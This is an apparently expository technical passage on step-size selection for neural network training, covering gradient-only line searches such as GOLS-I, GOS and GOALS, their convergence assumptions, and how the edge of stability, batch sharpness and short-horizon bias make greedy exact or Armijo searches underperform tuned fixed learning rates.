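With dynamic sampling, the constant o_B changes at every evaluation, and the search mistakes these changes for changes in F. Differentiating removes the constant:

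F_B′(α) ≈ F′(α) + s_B.

If F(α) = ½(α − 1)², and the mini-batch at α = 1 adds a constant 0.3 to the loss while the mini-batch at α = 0.5 adds nothing, the measured losses are 0.3 and 0.125. The measured loss is therefore higher at the true minimum, α = 1, than at α = 0.5. The measured slopes are 0 and −0.5, the same as the slopes of F.

The tilt s_B remains, so slopes are noisy too, but they give a stronger signal near the minimum. At a distance t from the minimum of a parabola with curvature k, the loss is ½kt² above its lowest value and the slope is kt. If the loss has noise σ and the slope has noise τ, noise hides the difference in loss within about √(2σ/k) of the minimum, and the slope within τ/k. With k = 1, σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, these distances are 0.45 and 0.3. A mini-batch 100 times larger cuts both kinds of noise by a factor of ten, which reduces the distances to 0.14 and 0.03, so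 extra data improves a search based on the slope much faster than one based on the loss.

### Defining the target

Kafka and Wilke call the points their searches look for stochastic non-negative associated gradient projection points, or SNN-GPPs. The definition starts from a point x and any direction u of length 1. The point qualifies if, for every such u, there is a distance r for which

u · ∇f(x + λu) ≥ 0 for all λ between 0 and r.

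The condition means that after a short move away from x in any direction, the loss is not falling in that direction. Where the loss jumps, the gradient is taken from the smooth piece that contains the point, so the jump itself is ignored. In the stochastic version, where mini-batches are drawn at random, the condition only has to hold with probability above zero. Along a line, an SNN-GPP is a point where the sampled slope can change from negative to positive. The slope does not have to be zero there, which is useful because sampled slopes are almost never zero. A maximum is not an SNN-GPP, because the slope there changes from positive to negative.

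The slope changes sign at different points for different mini-batches, so Kafka and Wilke define a ball around the full-batch minimum that contains all of these points. On a line, the ball is an interval. If every mini-batch loss has one minimum along the line, the interval runs from the leftmost of these minima to the rightmost. Every mini-batch slope is negative to the left of the interval and positive to the right, but inside it the sign depends on which mini-batch is drawn.

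The ball can be too large to be useful. In the earlier example of a training set with two mini-batches, one loss has its minimum at α = 4 and the other at α = −2. At any step size between 0 and 4, a randomly drawn mini-batch therefore has a negative slope half the time, although the full-batch minimum is at 1.

Requiring only a probability above zero is also a weak condition. If the slope noise were exactly normal, every point on the line would meet it. With real data, the most extreme mini-batches determine the edge of the ball, so the ball can be much wider than the region where sign changes usually occur.

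### Bisection with noisy slopes

The simplest slope-based search is the bisection method from the first section. Kafka and Wilke start with trial steps of 5 and about 13, lengthen the interval until the slope at its right end is positive, and then halve it until it is 10⁻¹² wide. That takes about 44 halvings from a width of 13.

The following table shows the first halvings of [0, 3] on the parabola, with slope noise of 0.3 and a new mini-batch for each evaluation. Each row assumes that the earlier signs were correct.

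| Interval | Midpoint | True slope | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| [0, 1.5] | 0.75 | −0.25 | 20% |
| [0.75, 1.5] | 1.125 | 0.125 | 34% |

A wrong sign always discards the minimum, but it does little damage. If the slope at 0.75 wrongly appears positive, the search keeps [0, 0.75]. The slopes inside this interval are mostly negative, so the search moves right again and ends near 0.75. The final error is about the distance between the minimum and the point where the wrong sign occurred, and wrong signs are rare far from the minimum. In this example, about 98% of searches end between 0.56 and 1.69, where the full-batch loss is at most half its starting value. Golden-section search lacks this protection because, once its two test points are close together, its comparisons are close to coin tosses wherever the interval lies.

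Bisection also ignores how steep the slope is at the start. The mini-batch that set the direction overstates the steepness, but the slope there is always negative, so the error has no effect. However, bisection needs many evaluations, and most are wasted because the interval soon becomes much narrower than the ball.

### GOLS-I: doubling and halving

The Gradient-Only Line Search that is Inexact (GOLS-I) needs far fewer evaluations. In the version that Kafka and Wilke compare with the probabilistic search, the first trial is the step size accepted in the previous search. The program computes the slope there on a new mini-batch and accepts the step if

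0 < F′(α) ≤ 0.9·|F′(0)|.

If the slope is negative, the program doubles the step size until the slope turns positive. If the slope is positive but too steep, the program halves the step size until the slope turns negative.

On the parabola with exact slopes, the test accepts step sizes between 1 and 1.9, so the first trial passes only if it overshoots the minimum. A trial of 0.6 has slope −0.4, and the search doubles it to 1.2 and stops. A trial of 2.5 has slope 1.5, which is too steep, so the search halves it twice and stops at 0.625. (These examples leave out the limits on the step size. The lower limit is 10⁻⁸. The upper one is 10⁷ or 1/‖d‖, whichever is smaller, so the parameters never move farther than a distance of 1 in one step.)

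The first search of a run starts from 10⁻⁸, the step size at which the Armijo search got stuck. The slope there is about as large as at the start of the line, so GOLS-I keeps increasing the step size. On a network with ten hidden layers, its first search took 28 evaluations to reach a step size of around 1.

Unlike bisection, GOLS-I compares the new slope with the starting slope, which is too steep on average. If it is four times too steep, the test on the parabola accepts step sizes up to 4.6, even though any step above 2 raises the full-batch loss. Noise then tends to lengthen the steps over a run, because a chance negative slope doubles the step size and the search halves it again only if it measures a slope above 3.6. The effect should be largest for small mini-batches, where the starting slope is most exaggerated.

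### GOS: a straight line through two slopes

The gradient-only surrogate (GOS) replaces repeated doubling and halving with one calculation. If the loss is a parabola, its slope is a straight line, and two slopes determine where that line crosses zero. With a trial step α₁,

α* = α₁ · (−F′(0)) / (F′(α₁) − F′(0)).

On the parabola with a trial step of 3, the slopes are −1 and 2, so α* = 3 · 1/(2 + 1) = 1, the exact minimum. If noise changes the second slope to 1.7 or 2.3, α* becomes 1.11 or 0.91.

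GOS uses the formula only if the slope at α₁ is positive. If the slope is negative, GOS takes the trial step, even though the two slopes may indicate a minimum farther out, because extrapolation amplifies noise. At a trial step of 0.5, the true slope is −0.5 and the formula would again give 1, but a measured slope of −0.8 would give 2.5, and −0.2 would give 0.625. In *Empirical study towards understanding line search approximations for training neural networks*, Chae and Wilke tried both rules on the breast-cancer data. With extrapolation, the training error fell for about 100 evaluations and then rose again. Without it, training was more stable and reached lower errors.

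The same study asked which measurements are worth using. Chae and Wilke fitted parabolas in five ways:

- to three loss values
- to the slopes at both ends
- to three different mixtures of losses and slopes

Chae and Wilke fitted each kind of parabola 200 times along one line with mini-batches of 50. The fits that included the slope at the start predicted step sizes with the least spread. The fit to slopes alone had a small spread, but its average was the farthest from the full-batch minimum. They attribute this to the simple shape of the parabola. The overstated starting slope may also contribute. With a starting slope of −4 instead of −1 and a trial step of 3, the formula gives a step of 2 instead of 1.

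The other consistently good fit used the loss and slope at the start and one loss value at the trial point, as the parabolic search of Mutschler and Zell does. With dynamic sampling, that formula was useless at a measuring distance of 0.1, but at a distance of 3, loss noise of 0.1 changes the fitted coefficient a = 0.5 by only about 0.016. Loss values are therefore usable if the points are far apart and the curve is a parabola over that distance. In Chae and Wilke's tests, the best fits combined losses and slopes when the mini-batch size was 10 on a three-layer network. Slopes alone gave the lowest errors with mini-batches of 1,000.

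### GOALS: an acceptance test and a bracket

The gradient-only approximation line search (GOALS), by Chae and colleagues, adds two parts to GOS. The first is an acceptance test, the strong Wolfe condition on the slope, |F′(α₁)| ≤ c·|F′(0)|. The experiments use c = 0.9.

The second part applies when the trial step fails. If the slope is still steeply negative, the program doubles the step until the slope is no longer steeply negative. If the slope is then too steeply positive, the program applies the GOS formula between two points whose slopes have opposite signs, replaces one of them with the new point, and repeats until the slope is small enough. This is the regula falsi, a classical method for finding where a function crosses zero.

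Chae and colleagues consider steps that are too short less dangerous than ones that are too long, which can make training diverge. The test does little to exclude short steps because, as in the probabilistic search, the overstated starting slope weakens it. With c = 0.9, overstating the slope by just over 11% is typically enough for even a tiny step to pass.

The first trial step size can be the optimizer's default learning rate or 1/‖d‖, and each later search can start from that value again or from the previous step size. The experiments with large networks compared three settings.

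| Setting | First trial | Later searches start from |
|---|---|---|
| GOALS-1 | default learning rate | the same default |
| GOALS-2 | default learning rate | the previous step size |
| GOALS-3 | 1/‖d‖ | the previous step size |

### Forty-three small problems

The comparison on 43 small problems with mini-batches of 10, in which the Armijo search failed, also included an early form of Kafka and Wilke's GOLS-I. This version kept doubling the step size while the slope at the new point was no larger than |F′(0)|, and took the longest step that passed. They judged the results mainly by error and broke ties by the amount of computation used.

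| Search | What it compares | Forward-pass units per step | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-section | losses | 42.8 | 3 problems |
| Armijo | losses | 4.75 | none |
| Bisection | signs of slopes | 83.3 | 6 problems |
| Early GOLS-I | sizes of slopes | 10.4 | 34 problems |

On the Glass1 data, the slope-based searches lengthened their steps about tenfold while the network crossed a flat region and then shortened them again. Golden-section search took steps that varied around a constant level, which Kafka and Wilke attribute to the constants in its bracketing phase. They describe the method as behaving like a fixed learning rate.

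SGD without a search takes 2 units of computation per step, so each early GOLS-I step took about as much computation as five SGD steps. The tests on the 43 problems included no SGD runs at a fixed learning rate, so they show which search is best but not whether searching is worthwhile. Only a separate test on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, included fixed rates, and there the search beat the best of three rates spaced a factor of ten apart. The networks in the main experiment were also tiny, with at most 47 units in each hidden layer.

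### Against the probabilistic search

Kafka and Wilke compared GOLS-I with the original code of the probabilistic search on a breast-cancer dataset, MNIST and a 10,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, giving both methods the same number of evaluations.

With mini-batches of 100 or 200, GOLS-I generally trained faster than the probabilistic search. On the CIFAR-10 subset with one hidden layer and mini-batches of 100, it brought the training error below 10% within 5,000 evaluations, while the probabilistic search got it no lower than 50% in 10,000. The gain in test error was smaller or absent. With three hidden layers, the two searches had similar test errors on MNIST, and the probabilistic search had the lower one on CIFAR-10. Kafka and Wilke attribute this to its slower training, which delayed overfitting.

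With mini-batches of 10, the probabilistic search trained the three-layer networks better than GOLS-I on both image datasets. GOLS-I took longer steps along poor search directions, as its loose acceptance test would produce. But at this batch size the probabilistic search became unstable on the breast-cancer data and on MNIST with one hidden layer, while GOLS-I remained stable.

Kafka and Wilke report that they could not reproduce most of Mahsereci and Hennig's training curves, and they suspect differences in the initial weights. Their results therefore compare GOLS-I with their own runs of the probabilistic search, which may not reflect its best performance.

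GOLS-I also reached its upper step limit on some of the breast-cancer networks. At that limit, every step moves the parameters about the same distance, so the search no longer adapts to the loss. To show that GOLS-I is more than a fixed rule, Kafka and Wilke trained a network with ten hidden layers. After the first step, searches used up to 11 evaluations but averaged 1.3, compared with 2.7 for the probabilistic search.

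### ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0

Chae and colleagues tested slope-based searches on two larger networks, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0, both trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs with mini-batches of 128. On each network, they took search directions from SGD, Adam and RMSProp. The baseline used each optimizer's default learning rate. Every evaluation drew a new mini-batch, so all methods computed the same number of gradients in 350 epochs, and a search that used more gradients per step took fewer steps.

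To measure each method's robustness, they summed the gaps between its accuracy and the best accuracy on each of the six combinations. The table gives these sums in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Largest single test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOS | 1.55 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| GOALS-1 | 1.46 | 6.38 | 4.05 |
| Fixed default rate | 1.69 | 7.35 | 4.07 |
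| GOALS-3 | 1.60 | 11.51 | 8.04 |
| GOALS-2 | 8.38 | 13.72 | 7.50 |

Chae and colleagues recommend GOALS-1 as the most robust choice for both training and testing. It has the best training score by a small margin, but GOS, which has no convergence proof, has by far the best test score. Most of that lead comes from SGD on EfficientNet-B0, where GOS reached 89.44%, GOALS-1 85.39% and the fixed rate 85.37%. The default rate of 0.01 was probably too low, and GOALS-1 almost always accepted it. Without that combination, the test scores would be 1.83 for GOS, 2.33 for GOALS-1 and 3.28 for the fixed rate.

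The two settings that started each search from the previous step size were unreliable. GOALS-2 cut Adam's test accuracy on the ResNet-18 from 93.30% to 86.08%, and GOALS-3 cut RMSProp's on EfficientNet-B0 from 89.44% to 81.51%. Chae and colleagues observed that the step size drifted almost to zero in some of these runs. They blame errors in the quadratic model. The acceptance test would make the problem worse, because it accepts tiny steps and the next search then starts from one.

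In a second experiment, on MNIST with three hidden layers, SGD with a fixed rate of 0.1 had the best (lowest) test score across four mini-batch sizes from 10 to 1,000. It scored 3.47, compared with 5.43 for GOS, 10.24 for GOALS and 23.81 for GOLS-I. GOS had the highest accuracy at every size except 10. SGD's result depended on choosing the right rate, since rates of 1 and 10 left the network at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

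### What the convergence proofs assume

The first proof, by Kafka and Wilke, concerns functions they call "descendible" and sequences of steps that each end where the slope along the line is still negative. By definition, every such sequence on these functions converges to an SNN-GPP. The theorem concludes that the limit is in the ball of SNN-GPPs, so nearly all of the conclusion is already in the definition. Kafka and Wilke also acknowledge that, with the settings they used, the inexact search may overshoot and so does not always produce such sequences.

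They again assume a form of unimodality for the losses they consider appropriate for machine learning. They call a function weakly unimodal if its SNN-GPPs form one connected cluster, which they express as a "dense set". A smooth full-batch loss with two separate minima along a line has two clusters, so it fails this condition.

*Gradient-only line searches* (Kafka and Wilke) uses a different argument, based on Lyapunov's theory of stability. For a full-batch loss, the paper assumes a smooth function that grows without limit in every direction and has a unique global minimum. It also assumes that every step from any other point lowers the loss. This last assumption is the restrictive one, because a search along the gradient cannot leave a second local minimum, where the gradient is zero. For example, the two-minima curve H from the first section has a unique global minimum near 2.52, but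 a search from 0 that stops at the first sign change ends near 1.02 and stays there.

For dynamic sampling, the proof requires that

∇f(x₁) · (x₁ − x₂) > 0

for every point x₁ outside the ball and every x₂ inside it. The loss must therefore rise along every straight path that leads outward from the ball, so no second cluster can exist on such a path. The proof for GOALS uses a similar argument and assumes that each search finds an SNN-GPP. But the acceptance test also passes steps that stop well before any sign change.

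A single cluster of sign changes is plausible along the update lines of a training run, because the full-batch loss there usually looks like a parabola. However, the proofs need the condition to hold everywhere, and *Investigating the interaction between gradient-only line searches and different activation functions* gives a counterexample. Kafka and Wilke trained a small network on the Iris data and followed one line through its parameter space. They found two clusters of sign changes, separated by a maximum, with Tanh, ReLU and ELU activations, but only one broad cluster with sigmoid. The line followed a random direction instead of a gradient, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in training.

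Where there are two clusters, a doubling search can jump over both. On the curve H, a GOLS-I trial step of 0.9 has slope −0.64, so the search doubles it to 1.8. That point is past the first minimum and the hump, and its slope is −0.21, so the search doubles again to 3.6. There the slope is positive and the search stops, at a loss of 8.12 compared with 6.55 at the start. On a parabola with exact slopes, the search cannot end at a higher loss than it started with, because doubling from a point before the minimum never goes beyond twice the distance to it. The distance limit in GOLS-I may stop the search earlier, but GOLS-I does not compare losses, so it would not detect the mistake.

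### ReLU networks

The sign of the slope cannot guide the search where the slope is zero. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so its derivative there is zero. If a long step pushes a unit's inputs below zero for all training examples, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero and the unit stops learning. If enough units stop learning this way, the loss is flat over a region, which violates the assumptions of the Lyapunov argument. GOLS-I is prone to this because it favors steps that overshoot.

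The same study of activation functions trained small networks on 11 datasets with mini-batches of 32. With GOLS-I, ReLU networks had much higher losses than networks with any of the other five activation functions. Neither making the hidden layer four times wider nor using six hidden layers with a different optimizer had much effect. The ReLU networks trained much better with a hand-tuned fixed step size of 0.05, so the step sizes from GOLS-I caused at least part of the problem.

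A more cautious bisection search starts at the minimum step size and lengthens the step gradually until the slope first turns positive. It trained ReLU networks successfully on three of the four datasets tested but failed on Iris, the smallest. Using all the Iris training data for every evaluation lowered the average training loss by only 0.022, so sampling noise was not the main cause of the failure. Kafka and Wilke conclude that the descent directions on Iris lead into flat regions.

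Changes to the network helped more than changes to the search. Batch normalization recenters the inputs to each layer, so a unit is less likely to be off for every example. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, give the gradient a path around units that are off. Kafka and Wilke found that these features could alleviate the difficulties with ReLU and improved training with GOLS-I for all six activation functions.

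## Would an exact line search on the full-batch loss train networks well?

An exact line search would probably not train networks well over a long run. On image datasets small enough for full-batch training, line searches usually do worse than a well-tuned fixed learning rate, even though stepping to the minimum lowers the loss more on that step. This is probably because the step size affects how sharply curved the loss becomes later in training. Line searches do better than fixed steps on some problems, mainly those where the curvature falls as the loss falls.

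### Three step sizes on a parabola

Take a loss with one parameter and curvature λ, L(x) = ½λx². The gradient is λx, so a step of size α along the negative gradient moves x to (1 − αλ)x, and the loss along the line is

F(α) = ½λx²·(1 − αλ)².

The minimum is at α = 1/λ, which takes x to 0. The Armijo condition accepts α if (1 − αλ)² ≤ 1 − 2cαλ, which simplifies to α ≤ 2(1 − c)/λ. Repeating the same step size multiplies x by 1 − αλ each time, so x shrinks only if α is below 2/λ. At exactly 2/λ, x flips between two points of equal loss, and above 2/λ, x grows in magnitude without limit.

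For λ = 10 and x = 1, where the loss starts at 5, the numbers are as follows.

| Step size | What it is | Loss after one step | Loss after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/λ, the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 2(1 − c)/λ, the Armijo limit for c = 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 2/λ, the stability limit | 5 | 5 |
| 0.21 | just above the limit | 6.05 | 33.6 |

With several parameters, an exact search chooses a step size of 1/q, where q is the curvature along the gradient. Since q is at most the sharpness, one exact step can exceed the stability limit. For example, if the curvatures are 10 and 1 and the gradient is (1, 3), then q = 1.9 and the exact step size is 0.53, above the sharper parameter's limit of 0.2. The loss falls, but the sharper parameter ends up 4.3 times as far from its minimum. The next gradient points mostly along that parameter, so the next exact step size is only 0.11.

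Ashmitha R and Frochte (2026), in *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking*, tested whether this relation between step size and curvature holds in real networks. Across three image datasets, the accepted Armijo step tended to be shorter when the loss was sharper, with a correlation of −0.91 to −0.95 between the logarithms of step size and sharpness. Removing the overall trend of each run weakened the correlation to between −0.60 and −0.70.

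### The edge of stability

On a fixed parabola with curvature λ, the best step size is 1/λ, and a step size near 2/λ makes little progress. But the curvature of a network's loss changes during training, as Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 using full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes the two stages that Cohen's group found. In the first, progressive sharpening, the sharpness climbs until it reaches 2/η, which would be about 200 for η = 0.01. In the second, the edge of stability, the sharpness hovers around that value, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches.

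Alex Damian and colleagues explained why training does not diverge there. Let x be the distance from the valley floor along the sharpest direction and λ the sharpness. In simplified form, each step changes them as follows:

x becomes (1 − ηλ)x,

λ becomes λ + η(a − bx²).

Here a is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness λ, and b measures how strongly oscillation across the valley lowers it. While λ is below 2/η, x shrinks and λ rises. Once λ passes 2/η, x grows and changes sign at every step. Eventually bx² exceeds a, so λ falls back below 2/η and x shrinks again. The two effects balance at λ = 2/η and x² = a/b.

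*Rod Flow* (2026) illustrates the effect with the two-parameter loss L(x, y) = √(1 + x²y²). Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is x². With η = 0.5, the stability limit is 4. Gradient descent started at (3, 0.1) bounces across the valley, and the loss rises from 1.04 to 2.29 in two steps before it falls. After seven steps x is below 2, and the run settles near x = 1.85, where the sharpness is 3.4. An exact line search from the same point reaches the valley floor in one step, at x ≈ 3, where the sharpness is 9. The line search does better on this loss because every point on the valley floor is a minimum. A network usually still has much of its loss left to reduce when its sharpness reaches such a level, and the high sharpness then keeps later steps short.

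A recent theory, central flow, models the average path of gradient descent instead of its oscillations. This path follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), constrained so that the sharpness never exceeds 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), the oscillations add a "sharpness-reduction force" to gradient flow. Central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in real runs the sharpness overshoots at first. *Edge Flow* (2026) attributes the overshoot to the time the oscillations need to grow after the sharpness crosses the limit. When several curvatures reach the limit, the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η.

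A fixed learning rate limits how high the sharpness can rise, but a line search does not. It shortens the step whenever the sharpness rises, and a shorter step allows the sharpness to rise further.

### Armijo on full batches

In *On the Interplay Between Stepsize Tuning and Progressive Sharpening*, Roulet, Agarwala and Pedregosa (2023) compared an Armijo line search with fixed step sizes near the largest that did not diverge. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-34 on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. The loss was the squared error with a little weight decay. The Armijo search used c = 10⁻⁴, started from a step size of 1 and shortened it by 20% after each failed trial.

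The Armijo search lowered the loss at every step on all three networks, as it is designed to, while the loss under fixed steps rose and fell. Yet the search trained the networks much worse. Sharpness rose higher under the search than under any other method, and the search's step size kept shrinking. The product of step size and sharpness stabilized around 2 for fixed steps, but for the search it stayed far below 2 on the fully connected network and near but often below 2 on the other two.

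The parabola predicts part of this. With c = 10⁻⁴ the Armijo limit is 1.9998/λ, just below 2/λ, but shortening the step by 20% at a time returns a step between about 1.6/λ and 2/λ. Roulet and his coauthors found that the search performed much better with c = 0 and a shortening factor close to 1, which brings the step nearer to 2/λ. The parabola doesn't explain why the product was so low on the fully connected network.

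The experiments are small, and the fixed steps benefited from tuning. Ashmitha R and Frochte saw the same pattern of rising sharpness and shrinking steps with an Armijo search on a ResNet-18.

### The step to the minimum against a step twice as long

Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024), in *Stepping on the Edge*, tested the exact search more directly. Besides a backtracking search, they tried stepping to the minimum of the local parabola, computed from the slope and curvature along the update direction. Full-batch losses along update lines usually look like parabolas, so this is close to an exact line search.

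On several datasets, networks and losses, both methods did worse than a tuned constant learning rate, although the backtracking search was sometimes ahead early in training. The chosen step sizes fell by three orders of magnitude during training while the gradient norm grew less than tenfold, so progress stalled. Both methods worked well on linear models, whose curvature does not change in this way.

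The model of Damian and colleagues shows how this happens. If the search always takes a step of s/λ, with s between 0 and 2, each step multiplies x by 1 − s, so the oscillation dies out, in a single step if s = 1. Nothing then lowers the sharpness, which rises by sa/λ per step, so λ² grows by about 2sa per step. With a = 5, s = 1 and a starting sharpness of 10, the sharpness reaches 316 after 10,000 steps, and the step size drops from 0.1 to 0.003. A fixed learning rate of 0.02 would have held the sharpness near 100, with a step size six times the search's final one. In a real network a varies, so these numbers are only illustrative.

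Roulet and colleagues then multiplied the step to the parabola's minimum by a factor σ. Setting σ = 1 gives the greedy rule, and σ = 2 gives the longest step that leaves the parabola's value no higher than at the start.

| σ | Result with full batches |
|---|---|
| 1 | largest immediate drop in loss, always worse over the run than σ = 2 |
| 2 | as good as a tuned constant rate or better in most tests |
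| 2.0625 | better than σ = 2 on every problem but one |
| 2.5 | usually diverged, early or late |

With σ near 2, the sharpness didn't rise and even fell slightly, and the step size grew during early training, much like the warm-up that practitioners schedule by hand. In a language-model test with the RMSProp optimizer, however, the constant rate did better. The comparison between the two rules is the best evidence against exact line searches, because they use the same information and direction and differ only in how far they step.

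### Polyak step sizes

Boris Polyak proposed in 1969 to choose the step size from the remaining loss:

α = (L(x) − L*)/‖∇L(x)‖²,

where L* is the lowest possible loss. The rule requires no trial evaluations. It comes from the same expansion of the squared distance to the solution as the convergence proof for the stochastic Armijo search. For a convex loss, Polyak's α maximizes the reduction in that distance that the expansion guarantees.

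In their 2023 experiments, Roulet and his coauthors tested Polyak steps with L* set to 0 and the step size capped at 1. With full batches, these steps outperformed both the Armijo search and fixed steps. The loss fluctuated, the sharpness levelled off at low values, and the product of step size and sharpness oscillated around 2, sometimes going well above it. The longest steps came only after the sharpness had fallen.

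On the one-parameter parabola, the Polyak step is ½λx²/(λx)² = 1/(2λ), which covers only half the distance to the minimum, so the good results need another explanation, probably flat directions. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the loss at the point (0.01, 3) is 0.45, almost all of it from the flat direction, and the squared gradient norm is only 0.1. The Polyak step is therefore 4.5, more than twenty times the stability limit of 0.2. The loss rises to 1.1 because the sharp parameter jumps to −0.44. The gradient is now 14 times as long, and the next Polyak step is 0.057. Long steps thus alternate with short ones, and in a network the overshooting would also lower the sharpness.

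### The effect of the batch size

Roulet and his coauthors repeated the 2023 comparison with mini-batches from all of CIFAR-10. On the fully connected network, the results depended heavily on the batch size.

| Batch size | Armijo search | Polyak steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | often took the maximum step of 1, above the edge, and did far worse than a fixed step | also poor |
| 1,024 | trained well, with some sharpening, below the edge | similar final loss, slower at first and faster later |
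| 4,096 | steadily rising sharpness, shrinking steps, poor training | trained well |

The mini-batch that sets the direction overestimates the slope, which lengthens the step and can explain this pattern. With 4,096 images the error is small, and the search stays below the edge as it does with full batches. With 1,024 the error probably brings the step closer to the edge, and with 256 it makes the step too long. The good results of the stochastic Armijo search in earlier work may therefore be partly due to a fortunate batch size. The 2024 experiments fit this explanation because the best σ fell as the batch size decreased, and at some sizes σ = 1 beat σ = 2.

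### Batch sharpness

With SGD, the sharpness of the full-batch loss levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano looked for the quantity that reaches 2/η instead. For a mini-batch B with gradient g_B, let q_B be the curvature of its own loss along g_B. They define batch sharpness as

(average of q_B·‖g_B‖²) / (average of ‖g_B‖²),

with both averages over random mini-batches. In their runs it rose during early training and then hovered around 2/η, whatever the batch size. When they raised the learning rate partway through a run, the loss spiked and batch sharpness settled at the new, lower value of 2/η.

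This says how far an ordinary SGD step goes on the mini-batch's own curve. On a parabola, a step of size α changes the loss of the mini-batch by −α‖g_B‖² + ½α²q_B‖g_B‖². Writing S for batch sharpness, the average change is

(−α + ½α²S) · (average of ‖g_B‖²).

This change in loss is lowest at α = 1/S and returns to zero at α = 2/S. If S = 2/η, the lowest point is at η/2, so an exact search on the same mini-batches would typically stop halfway along the actual step, η. On average, the actual step leaves the loss of its own mini-batch unchanged. The ratio was similar on the full-batch loss of Mutschler and Zell's ResNet-20, where a learning rate of 0.05 would have landed near the minimum but 0.1 trained best.

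Training still makes progress because the next mini-batch is different and because the step falls short of the minimum in flatter directions.

Liao and colleagues explain why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. Gradient noise pushes x around even when λ is below 2/η, so the oscillation is larger than in full-batch training and lowers the sharpness further. In the notation above, the balance requires an average x² of a/b. If each step adds noise of variance η²v to x, where v is the gradient variance along the sharpest direction, then x² stays level only if the sharpness is below 2/η by about

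ηbv/(2a).

Because v is inversely proportional to batch size, small batches lead to flatter regions, and the gap disappears with full batches. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees with measurements on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

The factor of two holds for plain SGD. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with momentum β, batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At β = 0.9, these are 0.2/η and 3.8/η. For small batches, the minimum of the mini-batch's parabola is at 5η. Momentum makes the total effect of each gradient a step of 10η, which is again twice the distance to the minimum. For large batches, the minimum is at about 0.26η, and the factor of two no longer holds.

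The 2026 study also defines batch sharpness slightly differently, as the average of q_B itself, so the derivation above no longer gives the exact average change in loss. Both studies cover only image classification, mostly on subsets of CIFAR-10, but Cai and colleagues observed the edge of stability widely in language-model pretraining.

### Short-horizon bias

Noise creates another problem for greedy step sizes, even if the sharpness never changes. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied a noisy quadratic in which every mini-batch has the right curvature but a randomly shifted minimum. For a parameter at distance x from the true minimum, with curvature h and shift variance s², a step of size α changes the average squared distance to

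(1 − αh)²x² + α²h²s².

The first term is progress and the second is noise. Adding up the expected loss over all parameters and minimizing it gives the best step size for the next update:

α = (sum of h²x²) / (sum of h³(x² + s²)).

Because the curvature is cubed in the denominator, the sharp directions have most of the influence on the best step size. Suppose two parameters have curvatures h of 10 and 0.1, with shift variances of 1/h as in the experiment of Wu and colleagues. If their squared distances from the minimum start at 0.1 and 100, the expected loss starts 5.5 above its minimum, and the best step size for the next update is 0.055.

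| Step sizes | Excess loss after 1 step | Excess loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| best for the next update, every time | 5.20 | about 2.3 |
| 0.1 throughout | 5.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 for 280 steps, then 0.01 | 5.40 | 0.05 |

The greedy rule reaches the lowest loss after the first step because it reduces the noise in the sharp parameter. It then keeps shortening its steps to limit that noise, so the flat parameter, which accounts for most of the loss, hardly moves. The best of the three runs leaves the noise in the sharp direction for most of training and removes it at the end.

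Wu and colleagues found the same with 1,000 parameters over 250 steps, choosing both the learning rate and the momentum. A schedule optimized for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. The effect requires both noise and unequal curvatures. Without noise, greedy choices of learning rate and momentum are optimal on a quadratic and equivalent to the conjugate gradient method.

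Short-horizon bias therefore cannot explain why the Armijo line search fails on full batches, where there is no noise. It matters when directions come from mini-batches. Even a perfect estimate of the full-batch loss would not remove it then, because the estimate only improves the choice of the next step.

Their network experiments looked more than one step ahead and still showed the bias. On MNIST, a learning-rate schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps gave a training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times higher than a schedule tuned for 20,000 steps did. Adapting the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead quickly drove it to very small values. Using one mini-batch for the whole lookahead instead made the learning rate so large that training became unstable, which the overstated slope under static sampling would explain.

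### Where a line search beats a fixed step

A fixed step must be short enough for the sharpest region that training passes through. If the curvature falls as training proceeds, a line search can lengthen its steps while the fixed step stays short. Vaswani and Babanezhad (2025) prove a version of this in *Armijo Line-search Can Make (Stochastic) Gradient Descent Provably Faster*, for losses whose curvature is at most a constant plus a multiple of the loss.

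The one-parameter exponential loss L(x) = e^(−x), whose curvature equals its value, shows the mechanism. Starting from x = 0, a fixed step size of 1 gives a loss of 0.37 after one step and 0.08 after ten, and the loss then falls roughly like one over the number of steps. A step of size α moves x by u = α·e^(−x), so the Armijo condition becomes e^(−u) ≤ 1 − cu. For c = ½, this allows any u up to 1.59 at every x. Each step can therefore cut the loss to a fifth of its value, which brings it to about 10⁻⁷ after ten steps.

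For logistic regression on data that a linear boundary separates perfectly, Vaswani and Babanezhad prove that an Armijo search reduces the loss to ε in a number of steps proportional to (ln 1/ε)². A constant step size that lowers the loss at every step needs on the order of 1/ε steps, and larger constant step sizes need on the order of 1/√ε. Ignoring constant factors, reaching ε = 10⁻⁶ takes about 190 steps with the Armijo search, a million with the first kind of constant step size and a thousand with the larger ones. They extend the result to some non-convex losses, including those of certain two-layer networks with smooth activations on separable data.

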